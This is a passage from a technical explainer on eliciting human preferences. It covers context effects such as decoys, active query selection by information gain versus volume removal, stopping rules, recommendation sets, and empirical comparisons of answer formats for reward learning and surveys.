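A learner that ignores the change in scale will treat less careful choices as evidence of weaker preferences. Suppose the user with w = 0.8 has a scale of 5 when choosing between two options and 3 when choosing from three. A's utility is 0.6 higher than B's before scaling, so the scaled difference is 3 in the pair and 1.8 in the larger set. A learner with answers from both formats can detect the change in scale because it shrinks every utility difference by the same proportion, while a decoy or a compromise changes some differences much more than others.

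### Irrelevant options in pooled pairs

Even when people compare only two options at a time, a third option can affect the result when the learner combines answers from many people. Suppose 60% of people rank three designs blue, red, green, and the other 40% rank them red, green, blue. Blue beats red 60–40. If the learner asks about all three pairs equally often, red wins 70% of its comparisons because everyone prefers it to green, while blue wins only 60%. A Bradley–Terry reward model therefore scores red highest, although it would have scored blue highest without green in the data.

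*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a simulation of this kind of reversal. With two options, a model trained on the reward scores almost always produced the one that the majority preferred. After the researchers added a third option to the data, the model almost always produced the other of the original two. The paper proposes using a voting rule called a maximal lottery instead. If one option beats each of the others by a majority, this rule picks it. The rule's output stayed the same when the third option was added. In the example, it would pick blue with or without green. Its drawback is that it uses only the majorities, so it would ignore that 40% of people rank blue last.

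### Remedies and what they cost

For similar options, the learner can use a response model in which they compete mainly with each other. The nested logit model puts options into groups and gives each group g a weight of

$$\Big(\sum_{i \in g} e^{u(i)/\lambda}\Big)^{\lambda}$$

where λ is between 0 and 1. The chance of picking from a group is its weight divided by the total. If the car and both buses have a utility of 0, the car has a weight of 1 and the buses together have $2^\lambda$. With λ = 1, the model reduces to the Luce formula and the car gets 33%. With λ = 0.5 it gets 41%, and as λ approaches 0 it gets 50%. The learner has to decide which options belong together and needs enough answers to estimate λ. The model of correlated utilities that Cherapanamjeri and colleagues fit to best-of-three choices needs no groups, but it has many more parameters.

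Neither model can reproduce the attraction effect, because both satisfy regularity. However small λ is, the buses' weight never falls below 1, so a second bus never raises the car's share. To represent attraction and compromise, the learner can add terms for an option's position in the set, as Simonson did. He estimated that dominating a decoy added 1.17 to an option's utility, which multiplies its odds by about 3. The learner can leave this bonus out when predicting a decision without the decoy. The correction works only if the learner can identify which options dominate others or lie in the middle, which is simple when options have two numerical attributes but much harder when they are essays.

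Changing the sets is often easier. The learner can remove near-copies of the same response and options that are worse than another option on every feature. It can also vary the sets so that each option is sometimes in the middle and sometimes at the end, as in Simonson's calculator study. Varying the sets spreads the bias across the options but doesn't remove it from any one answer, so it needs more queries and helps less when a person answers only a few.

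To find out whether any of this is necessary, the learner can show some people A and C alone and others A, B and C, then compare the odds of choosing A over C. The two groups should not overlap, since Huber and colleagues found a much smaller effect when the same students answered twice. The learner needs about 480 answers that name A or C in each format to have an 80% chance of detecting a 9-percentage-point shift from an even split.

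Language models can answer that many questions cheaply, so a developer who uses them as simulated respondents can run the check on every model. *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (2025) runs it by comparing how often a model picks an option with and without a decoy. The products should be new, because a model may have read about the classic examples. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) uses new products to test whether models that imitate particular people can predict those people's choices when a set includes a decoy or a compromise option.

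## Picking the options to show

How much a question reveals depends on its options as well as its format. If users make no mistakes, a forced choice between A and B can give 1 bit of information, while a choice between A and an exact copy of A gives none. A learner that can pick the options therefore needs a way to score possible questions before it asks one.

### The query loop

Most methods repeat the same steps:

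1. Draw a sample of plausible utilities from the learner's current beliefs.
2. For each candidate question, work out how likely each sampled user would be to give each answer, and turn these chances into a score.
3. Ask the question with the highest score.
4. Update the beliefs by Bayes' rule.
5. Stop when no remaining question is worth asking.

Suppose the sample contains four equally likely users, with w = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the candidate question is "A or B?" Under the Bradley–Terry model, with the utilities in the running example multiplied by 5, these users pick A 5%, 27%, 73% and 95% of the time. The average is 50%, so the learner has 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer. Even if the learner knew w, an average of 0.56 bits would remain, so the information gain is 0.44 bits. This estimate is rough because it uses only four samples, and the exact gain for a uniform w is 0.54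 bits. If the user picks A, the probability of w = 0.8 rises from 25% to 48%.

### Why volume removal fails

When Bıyık and colleagues published their robot study in 2019, a popular score was volume removal. It looks for the question whose answer should cut away the largest share of the remaining possibilities. If $\bar P(q)$ is the chance of answer q, averaged over the sampled users, the score is

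$$1 - \sum_q \bar P(q)^2$$

This method gives identical options the highest possible score, even though the answer reveals nothing about the user's weights. For a question with K options, the average chances add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is at least 1/K, with equality when all the chances are equal. No question can therefore score more than 1 − 1/K. If all K options are the same, every user picks each one with a chance of 1/K, whatever their weights, so the question reaches this maximum.

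Other questions can score the same as a question with identical options, but many useful ones score lower. The table uses the running example, with utilities multiplied by 5 and w distributed uniformly between 0 and 1.

| Pair | Average chance of each answer | Volume removal score | Information gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and a copy of A | 50% / 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| A and B | 50% / 50% | 0.50 | 0.54 |
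| A and C | 33% / 67% | 0.45 | 0.23 |

Volume removal gives the first two pairs the same score, and it ranks the useless pair above A and C. Bıyık and colleagues suggest that it worked in practice only because the search for the best question usually got stuck on a good one.

Information gain avoids the problem because it subtracts the user's own uncertainty about the answer from the learner's. With identical options the two are equal, so the gain is zero, its minimum. The best questions are ones where the learner can't predict the answer but each plausible user could give it confidently. Information gain needs no separate term for easiness and takes about as long to compute as volume removal.

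### Tests with simulated and real users

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two scores on four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, a car driving near another car, a robot tossing an object into baskets, and a robot arm reaching around obstacles. In each task, they created 100 users with random weights and chose every question from 500,000 candidate pairs. They measured learning by how closely the estimated weights matched the true weights in direction. Learning was faster with information gain than with volume removal in all four tasks, whether or not users could answer "About Equal". Users also gave far fewer wrong answers to questions chosen by information gain than to those chosen by volume removal, especially early on, and slightly fewer than to random questions.

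Offering an "About Equal" answer, modelled with a Rao–Kupper threshold, consistently reduced wrong answers under both scores. The "About Equal" replies were also informative, since discarding them slowed learning in every task except the control problem. When each simulated user had a different threshold that the learner didn't know, questions with "About Equal" still beat forced choices, but by less than when the learner knew the threshold.

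The extra "about equal" answer also helped volume removal, because identical options no longer got the top score, but this depends on the threshold. With the threshold of 1 used in the simulations, identical options score 0.64 out of a maximum of 0.67, because "about equal" is more likely than either of the other two answers. With a threshold of ln 2, or about 0.69, all three answers would be equally likely and identical options would get the top score again.

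In the user study, 15 people answered questions about the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 forced-choice questions per task, 15 from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each one. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. They could also tell the options apart more often with these questions, although this difference was statistically significant only for driving and tossing. In those two tasks, they then watched the behaviour each method had learned and on average preferred the one learned with information gain.

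This is good evidence against volume removal, but it shows less about how much careful selection improves on picking pairs at random, because the user study didn't test that comparison. Participants also couldn't answer "About Equal", so the evidence for offering that answer comes entirely from simulated users who followed the learner's own response model.

### When to stop

To decide when to stop, Bıyık and colleagues give each question Q a cost c(Q) and subtract it from the information gain. The robot stops when even the best question has a negative score:

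$$\max_Q \big[\text{gain}(Q) - c(Q)\big] < 0$$

The proof uses the fact that a question asked later reveals, on average, no more than the same question asked now, because earlier answers may already have given part of the information. So if no single question is worth asking now, no series of questions is worth asking either.

The proof assumes that the list is fixed in advance, and a learner that picks each question after seeing the last answer can sometimes do better. Suppose a customer's favourite is equally likely to be any of four ice cream flavours, and the learner can only ask "is it this one?" The first question gives 0.81 bits, so at a cost of 0.85 bits per question, a learner following the rule stops immediately. Asking until the favourite is known takes 2.25 questions on average and gives 2 bits, or 0.89 per question, which is more than the cost. The rule is therefore not optimal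 in general, although the loss from stopping is small here.

Since information is measured in bits and a user's time is not, Bıyık and colleagues set the cost of a question by simulation. They found when learning levelled off for 100 simulated users, chose the cost that would have stopped the questions around then, and tested it on 100 others. The total information minus cost came close to the best achievable in every task. They tested both a constant cost per question and one that was lower when the options differed mainly in a single feature, a difference that may be easier for people to judge.

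### Later work on robots

The loop also depends on the learner's initial beliefs. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) had people demonstrate a task, used the demonstrations to form a rough initial belief, and then refined it with comparisons. They prove that this order is more efficient than the reverse.

A poor demonstration can mislead the learner, though. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep it away from a laptop but ignore how close it passes to a person. A learner that treats both behaviours as deliberate will have a confident but wrong belief about how much distance from the person matters, and will waste its first questions correcting it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, have the robot first detect which features the demonstrations covered well. It keeps its beliefs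 about those, resets the neglected ones to an uninformative prior, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. The unchanged information gain score then picks pairs that differ on the neglected features.

The robot also tells the person which features to focus on, and the response model assumes the person ignores the rest. In simulation, the corrected starting belief beat the standard method by up to 30.8% with few questions. In a user study, the corrected belief and the explanations each improved learning, and each helped more when combined with the other.

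The 2019 method also assumed a linear utility. A neural network has too many weights to sample directly, so in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) sample from a much smaller set of directions in which the network can change. They tested this and four other ways of representing uncertainty on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 questions each. Of three selection scores, only information gain matched or beat random questions with all five methods. One of the other scores favored questions with the most unpredictable answers without subtracting the user's noise, which is also the flaw in volume removal.

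However, better questions didn't lead to clearly better behaviour. When Zhou and Biyik trained controllers on the learned rewards, all the methods performed about equally well. Most of the labels were also synthetic. With labels from a crowd of real people, none of the methods predicted preferences well, probably because they assume one set of preferences and the crowd had several.

### Later work on language models

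For language models, it is less clear that choosing questions carefully helps. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used DPO to train models of up to 7 billion parameters on pairs of their own responses, which other models labelled. Picking the pairs actively gave no consistent improvement over picking them at random, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. The researchers think a model's own responses are already varied and relevant enough for a random sample to work well.

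The one exception was Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness. Random selection lowered its average accuracy on standard benchmarks by 10 percentage points with one judge and 12 with another, because some runs collapsed. Active selection left the accuracy almost unchanged.

The study selected the prompts with the most varied responses, then the pairs with the largest gap between the model's own implicit scores. It didn't test information gain, which would give many of those pairs a low score because a large gap often means the model can already predict the winner. The result is therefore weaker evidence about the loop itself than about the need to consider the resources it uses and to include random selection in any test.

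*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) presents a method for choosing pairs of responses to train reward models, and proves a bound on the number of labels, which is lower for easier problems. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2026) uses information gain to find the best of several models. A prompt is most useful to annotate when the models that might be best give different responses to it.

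### Choosing questions for the decision

All these methods look for information, but that information may not be relevant to the decision. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) asks clinicians to compare pairs of patient outcomes. It picks the comparison expected to reveal the most about how well a treatment works by the clinicians' standards, rather than about their preferences as a whole.

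The expected value of information counts only improvements in the final choice. Calculating it directly takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 options there are about 500,000 pairs, and for each possible answer to each pair the learner has to search all 1,000 options again for the best recommendation. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) avoid these repeated searches by showing, in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, that if users answer without error, the best set to recommend is also a best set to ask about.

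The result concerns two ways of valuing a set S. As a recommendation, the user simply takes the favourite from the set, so its value is

$$R(S) = E_w\big[\max_{x \in S} u(x)\big]$$

As a question, the user names the favourite and the learner then recommends the best option in the whole catalogue, given that answer. Call the expected utility of that final recommendation Q(S). It differs from the expected value of information only by a constant, the utility the learner would get without asking. The proof has three steps:

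- For any set, Q(S) ≥ R(S), because after the answer the learner could always recommend the option that the user named.
- Take any question S and collect the final recommendations that would follow its possible answers into a new set S′. A user who could pick freely from S′ would do at least as well as one who had to accept the recommendation, so R(S′) ≥ Q(S).
- Let S* be the best set to recommend. Then Q(S*) ≥ R(S*) ≥ R(S′) ≥ Q(S), so no question of the same size beats S*.

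*On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) illustrates this with four laptops and two equally common types of user. Travellers care only about battery life, and video editors only about speed. The fast laptop scores 1 for speed and 0.05 for battery life, the long-lasting one scores the reverse, and two all-rounders score 0.6 on one quality and 0.5 on the other.

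| Laptops shown | Value as a recommendation | Value as a question |
|---|---|---|
| The two all-rounders | 0.6 | 1 |
| The fast one and the all-rounder with the longer battery life | 0.8 | 1 |
| The fast one and the long-lasting one | 1 | 1 |

Each all-rounder has an expected utility of 0.55, the highest of any single laptop, but together they make the worst pair to recommend. The fast and long-lasting laptops make the best pair, because each type of user finds an ideal option. By the theorem, this pair is also a best question. The other pairs are equally good questions, since any answer reveals the user's type. The theorem therefore doesn't work in reverse, because a best question can be a poor recommendation.

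The result is useful for shops and recommendation services, where the user may buy something or leave at any moment, because they can use the same page to offer the best available choice and ask the best available question. It also means that the learner never needs to invent options for its next question, although invented options can increase the information gain. The theorem covers only one question at a time, so it doesn't help a learner plan two questions that are useful only together.

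#### What survives errors

The theorem still holds if each wrong option has the same fixed chance of being picked, provided the learner may also use smaller sets. Each extra option then adds to the chance of a mistake, so the best set may not be the largest one allowed.

When errors follow the Luce formula, the best set to recommend is only nearly the best question. For a set of k options, with utilities multiplied by γ in the formula, Viappiani and Boutilier prove that its value falls short by at most

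$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\, L\!\left(\frac{k-1}{e}\right)$$

where L is the Lambert function, so that L(y) is the x for which $x e^x = y$. For pairs this is 0.28/γ. The guarantee can be too loose to be useful. In the running example with γ = 5 it allows a loss of 0.056, but the best pair is worth only 0.05 as a question even without errors. In one of their own examples, with very careless users, the best pair to recommend improved the final choice by 0.005 when used as a question, while the best question improved it by 0.020. With fewer errors, the same pair of options was best for both purposes.

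The laptop questions are also no longer tied when users make errors. With γ = 5, users choosing between the two all-rounders pick the one that is better for them only 62% of the time, because the utilities differ by 0.1. They pick correctly 99% of the time when choosing between the fast laptop and the long-lasting one.

#### Finding a good set quickly

Even without the second search, checking every set takes too long when the sets or the catalogue are large. A greedy learner instead starts with the option that has the highest expected utility, then keeps adding the option that raises the set's value most. If users make no errors, the set it builds has at least 75% of the best possible value for pairs and 63% for larger sets. In the laptop example, the learner starts with an all-rounder and finishes with a pair worth 0.8.

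Another method follows the second step of the proof. The learner starts with any set, replaces each option with the best item to recommend if the user chose that option, and repeats until nothing changes. Starting from the two all-rounders, this method reaches the best pair in one step. For catalogues with millions of items, Vendrov and colleagues let the features vary continuously, improve made-up options by gradient methods, and then replace them with the nearest real ones.

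### How selection changes with the format

For a forced choice between two options, the learner should avoid pairs that are nearly tied for every plausible user. A and B are a good pair even though their average utilities are equal, because most users clearly prefer one or the other. In the Bradley–Terry model, a larger difference in utility always makes a pair easier to judge, but options can also be too different to compare. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) allows for this with a model in which each user has an ideal point and prefers whichever option is closer to it. The noise grows with the squared distance from the ideal point, so two options that are both far from it are hard to judge.

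In that model, the best pair sits on either side of the learner's current estimate, at a moderate distance, along the direction where that estimate is least certain. Suppose the user's ideal is 1 unit from the estimate along that direction. If the options are 1 unit either side of the estimate, the difference between them is as large as the noise. If they are 0.1 or 10 units either side, the difference is only 27% of the noise. Nadagouda and colleagues assume that users become less reliable as the options move apart, so a designer should check how quickly this happens with real users.

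A don't-know answer makes some near-ties worth asking about, because users can report that the options are close instead of guessing. But the pair must be a near-tie for only some plausible users. If all of them would say "about equal", as when an option is paired with a copy of itself, the learner gains nothing by asking. The learner must also assign the don't-know answer its own probability, as Flanigan and Si's learner did, or it will keep avoiding the pairs where that answer helps most.

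For a best-of-set query, the learner should include options that different plausible users would choose. Ranking the options by expected utility and showing the top few usually fails. Suppose the catalogue in the running example also has two slightly worse versions of C, scoring 0.69 and 0.68 on both qualities. A and B have expected utilities of only 0.5, so the top three are all versions of C. If users answer without errors, they all pick the original C, so the query gives no information and the chosen option has a utility of 0.7. Showing A, B and C instead gives 1.57 bits, and the user's favourite has an expected utility of 0.79.

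When people make errors in their answers, adding a third option C to A and B can lower the information gain. A learner that scores pairs and triples with the same formula can then select the pair, but only if its response model accounts for how much more carelessly people choose when they have more to read.

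## Choosing a format and checking that it works

The best format depends on how quickly and carefully people answer, which the formulas treat as known. Several studies have measured speed or accuracy by testing different formats on real users. They mostly compare pairs with rankings, ratings or groups. None of the studies below asks people only for the best of a set, so a designer who wants to use that format has to measure speed and accuracy in a pilot.

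### Formats side by side

Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, gave 50 online workers one minute with each of three formats. The workers judged job offers on behalf of an imaginary person whose tastes the researchers had described, so the researchers could score the results. With pairs, the worker compared each new job with the favourite so far. With ranking, the worker placed each new job in an ordered list of all the jobs seen so far. With clustering, the worker named the best job and sorted the rest into good and bad.

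In one minute, workers answered about 15 pairwise queries or 8–10 ranking or clustering queries, and they reached similar utility with all three formats. Each query added one job, so ranking reached that utility after fewer jobs. Ranking was also the most popular format for a decision-making tool and clustering the least popular, even though slightly more workers said ranking took too much effort.

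The figure of 15 a minute probably overstates how fast people can compare pairs in general. The favourite stayed on the screen, so workers had to read only one new job with three attributes each time. Zintgraf and colleagues also tried the tool on two traffic experts in Amsterdam, who compared traffic-light settings with 11 objectives. The experts compared about five and eight pairs a minute. They stopped after 22 and 20 pairwise queries, but after 8 and 12 ranking queries. They chose the same setting when ranking but different ones when comparing pairs. Each expert spent longer on whichever format came first, so their times don't show which format is faster.

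The largest of these comparisons of formats is Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*. It covers 360 people, each of whom used one of six formats to improve either summaries of news articles or the colours of photos. Every format had an "I don't know" answer. Lists took longer per screen than pairs, but for summaries the time per item was about the same. (For photos, the paper's text reports no difference per item and its table reports a significant one.)

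Ou and colleagues also found that people use "I don't know" to report ties when they have no other way to do so. In the summary task, people who had to rank every item strictly ticked "I don't know" about six times as often as people who could rank items as equal. For photos, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant.

They recommend a list in which people rank the items and show how far apart the items are. For photos, this format reached the highest estimated utility. The text reports the same result for summaries, but in the table, pairs have a higher estimated utility than the list, and the list has no significant lead over the other ranking formats. Their advice to use pairs when fast decisions matter is better supported.

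#### Groups of robot movements

In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) had ten experts train a simulated hopping robot for 21 minutes with each of two formats. In one, the experts compared pairs of video clips. In the other, they picked two groups of clips and said which group was better, and the software turned each answer into several pairwise preferences. The experts produced 86.7% more preferences with groups. When checked against the true goal, 10.8% of the preferences from groups were wrong, compared with 12.8% of those from pairs. The experts found groups more efficient but harder to use.

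The gain in information is probably smaller than 86.7%, because preferences from one answer are not independent. In simulations where an algorithm chose the groups, robots trained with group comparisons did worse than robots trained with the same number of preferences from pairs. The robots that the experts trained with groups scored 61% higher on average, but with ten people this difference was not statistically significant.

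#### Pairs against picking from the whole pool

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) uses pairwise questions to find the response a user likes best from a fixed pool. Each question compares the current favourite with the response that might beat it by the most. The study had 960 participants and used pools of 20 meal suggestions or 40 images. When people followed their own tastes, the meal selected after ten questions beat the language model's default suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 77% when the pairs were random. For images after 20 questions, the figures were 82% and 79%, a difference within the margin of error.

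In best-of-N selection, the obvious alternative, people see the whole pool and choose the best response. Pădurean and colleagues argue that this becomes impractical as the pool grows, which is surely right for 1,000 responses, but they never tested it on people. Each meal suggestion is a single sentence, so reading all 20 might take little longer than comparing ten pairs. It is still unclear which format is better for small pools of short options.

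### Time and effort

The material people judge affects the time per answer far more than the format does. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), people took 25 seconds to compare two clips of a gesturing character and 31 seconds when they used a rating scale. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), the median judgement about an AI conversation took 47–48 seconds. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), choosing between two long responses to a difficult question took 419 seconds. When annotators also marked the passages they liked and disliked, the time rose by only 9%, to 455 seconds.

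Asking for a partial ranking instead of a full one doesn't necessarily make the task feel easier. Users in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) rated the mental effort of giving a full ranking at 2.25, giving a partial ranking at 3.00, and setting numerical limits at 3.75. A don't-know answer may help. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) includes "not sure" because it had reduced stress and fatigue in earlier image tests.

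### A budget in bits per minute

To combine speed and accuracy, a designer can multiply the capacity of one answer by the number of answers per minute. In this example, the pairwise speed comes from Zintgraf and colleagues. The other speed and both error rates are assumptions, although 10% is not far from the 12.8% that Kompatscher and colleagues measured for pairs.

| Format | Answers per minute | Error rate | Most bits per answer | Most bits per minute |
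|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 15 (measured) | 10% (assumed) | 0.53 | 8.0 |
| Best of four | 6 (assumed) | 20% (assumed) | 0.96 | 5.8 |

Pairs yield more bits a minute here, but fairly small changes reverse the result. Best-of-four yields more if people answer nine queries a minute instead of six, or err 10% of the time instead of 20%. It also yields more if the error rate for pairs is above about 15%, or people answer fewer than 11 pairs a minute. With the measured error rate of 12.8%, pairs would still yield more, at 6.7 bits a minute.

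Adding a don't-know answer could help more than changing the number of options. If all the errors come from guessing and people say "don't know" instead of guessing, the ceiling for pairs rises from 8 to 12 bits a minute. The extra answer would still be worthwhile if it slowed people to just over ten pairs a minute.

Long texts yield much less information per hour. At 419 seconds each, pairs with 10% errors give at most 4.6 bits an hour. If reading takes nearly all the time, a set of four new responses takes about as long as two new pairs, so choosing the best of four gives more information per hour than pairs only if its error rate is below about 17%. Asking for a full ranking of the four looks better still. When the responses are nearly equal in quality, a careful full ranking is worth about 3.8 pairs but requires only as much reading as two.

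The main use of these ceilings is to show which measurements a pilot needs.

### Which format for which purpose

| Purpose | Format | Reason | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding one good option | Pairs that set the favourite against its strongest rival | Each answer tests the option that the learner would recommend | An early mistake removes the true favourite |
| Estimating weights | A comparison with "about equal" | "About equal" limits the weights from both sides | People use it to save effort |
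| Measuring a population | A comparison with "no preference" and "don't know" as separate answers, and some repeated questions | Forced answers hide how many people have no preference | The people who decline differ from those who answer |
| Training a reward model | Pairs for short responses and rankings of three or four for long ones, with ties and "can't judge" as separate answers | Extra judgements take little time after the reading | Annotators favour longer responses |
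| Recording moral disagreement | A comparison with separate answers for "equally good" and "torn" | A reluctant choice may deserve less authority than a clear one | The answers may not predict what people do when they have to choose |

A learner that only has to find one good option should not use its questions to learn everything about the user. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, simulated people who say how many times better one option is than another. Their method compares the current leader with the highest-ranked option not yet compared with it, and updates the ranking after each answer. With 15 options, medium noise and 30 comparisons, it found the best option 68% of the time. A design for estimating all 15 scores accurately found it 61% of the time, the same as random questions.

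Calvo Pascual and Mazurek also suggest a stopping rule that people can understand. The learner stops when it estimates at most a 10% chance that its choice is more than 5% worse than the best. This saved 11–36% of the comparisons after the initial ones, but it depends on a realistic guess about how noisy people's answers are. When the guess was optimistic and the answers were very noisy, 17–18% of the choices made under the rule were more than 5% worse than the best.

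The learner should keep some probability on options that have lost once, to guard against the main risk in the first row. Pădurean and colleagues treat every answer as error-free, which worked well in their short sessions but is risky when people answer carelessly. If there are too many options to compare, the learner can start with accept/reject ratings, as Goldberger and Rudi do.

Choosing pairs to make ranking efficient can distort a survey's estimate of how many people have no preference. *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences* (2026) asked academics to compare publication venues and let them say that they were indifferent. The researchers first paired venues at random and later concentrated on venues with similar ranks. This is efficient for ranking, but similar venues should produce more indifferent answers. A survey that reports how many people have no preference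 therefore needs some random pairs as well.

For reward models, a designer can measure length bias if some pairs have a known better response. If annotators pick the better response 90% of the time when it is longer and 70% when it is shorter, the gap suggests that length affects their choices. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares annotators' preferences with scores on a list of criteria, found large differences between annotators, so an average can hide a few who perform badly.

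In the moral case, the designer has to decide what the answers are for. If an official will have to pick one patient, it may help to follow an answer of "torn" with "which would you pick if you had to?" and store both replies. If the aim is to find out where people disagree, the designer should keep "torn" as the result and not convert it into a vote for one side.

### A pilot

A pilot can be small. The numbers below are suggestions for comparing two formats:

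1. Recruit about 40 people from the group that will answer the real questions. Half should start with each format. In *To Rate or Not To Rate*, the format people preferred depended on which one they had used first, and in *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016), the last format had an advantage when people judged which results described them best.
2. Let everyone practise, then ask 20 questions in each format and record the time of each answer. *PERSONAJUDGE* removes pauses of more than 30 seconds, so that coffee breaks don't count as thinking.
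3. Make five of the 20 questions repeats of earlier ones, well separated and with the options in different positions. Include a few questions with an obvious answer, and a few in which the options are almost identical.
4. Estimate each person's utilities from one format and use them to predict the answers in the other.
5. Show each person the option that each format would have selected, without saying which is which, and ask which one they prefer.
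6. Put the measured speeds and error rates into the budget.

The fifth step matters most if the aim is to find a good option, because a format can produce fast, consistent answers and still lead to the wrong recommendation.

### Signs of failure

#### People answer repeated questions differently

If a person makes independent errors at rate e, two answers to the same pair differ with probability

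$$d = 2e(1 - e)$$

An error rate of 10% therefore produces different answers 18% of the time, and a rate of 20% does so 32% of the time. With 40 people and five repeats each, the margin of error on d is about 5 percentage points, or somewhat more because people differ. For best-of-four, an error rate of 20% should change the answer about 35% of the time.

If the changes are mostly between close options, the designer can offer "about equal" or choose pairs that are further apart. If people also change their minds about obvious questions, they are probably tired or have misunderstood the task, so the designer should shorten the session or rewrite the instructions. Good agreement can be misleading, because people may remember their first answer or miss the same factual mistake twice. Opinions can also shift between sessions, and *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison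 experiments* (2017) warns that one person's rating scale can change from day to day, so a few repeats on another day are useful.

#### Choices follow the position on the screen

When the software puts options on the left or right at random, each side should get about half the choices. With 800 answers, a share outside 46–54% is unlikely to be due to chance. A person who guesses on 20% of questions and always guesses left will pick the left option 60% of the time.

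*Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025) randomises both the order of the pairs and the sides, which stops this habit from favouring any one option. But randomising turns the bias into noise, so the person in the example still makes errors 10% of the time. The designer should also let people say that they can't decide, or require them to open both options before answering. If the habit remains, the response model can include a term for position.

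#### "Don't know" is as common for distant options as for close ones

If people answer "don't know" because they are indifferent, they should do so more often when the options are closer in utility. To check this, the designer can sort the pairs by estimated utility difference and compare the don't-know rates. The estimates should come only from the other answers, because a model that counts "don't know" as evidence of closeness will tend to produce this pattern even if indifference isn't the cause.

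A flat rate suggests that people are pressing the button for another reason, such as not knowing enough or wanting to avoid responsibility. The first thing to try is replacing it with two buttons, "about equal" and "can't judge". Until the rate behaves as expected, the learner should not treat the answer as evidence that the utilities are close. With responses from language models, a flat rate may also come from easy prompts, in which case the prompts need changing instead of the button.

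#### A few people give most of the don't-know answers

Suppose 40 people answer 20 questions each, and 160 of the 800 answers (20%) are "don't know". If everyone were equally likely to choose "don't know", the four people who chose it most would give about 30 of those 160 answers by chance. If those four give half of them, each has answered "don't know" to all 20 questions.

The designer should check the response times of people who often answer "don't know" before removing them. Ou and colleagues excluded people who spent less than three seconds on a screen of text or less than one second on an image. After these and several other checks, they kept 360 of 635 participants. People who answer slowly and carefully but often decline may really be undecided, and removing them would make the population look more decisive than it is. The learner can instead fit a separate don't-know threshold for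 each of them.

#### Estimates from one format don't predict answers in another

If someone makes errors on 10% of pairwise questions, even perfect estimates of their preferences would predict only 90% of their answers. The designer should therefore compare accuracy across formats with accuracy on new questions in the same format. Suppose estimates from pairwise answers predict other pairwise answers 85% of the time, but predict choices from larger sets much less accurately than estimates from other larger-set choices do. Then something about the set is changing the answers.

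If people are only more careless when choosing from the larger set, using a separate scale for each format is enough to correct for it. If they consistently choose a different option than their pairwise answers predict, the likely cause is a context effect from options such as a decoy or several near-copies. The designer can remove those options and test again. If the formats still disagree, the safest format is the one most like the real decision. For example, a shop that shows customers four laptops at a time should learn from choices among four laptops.
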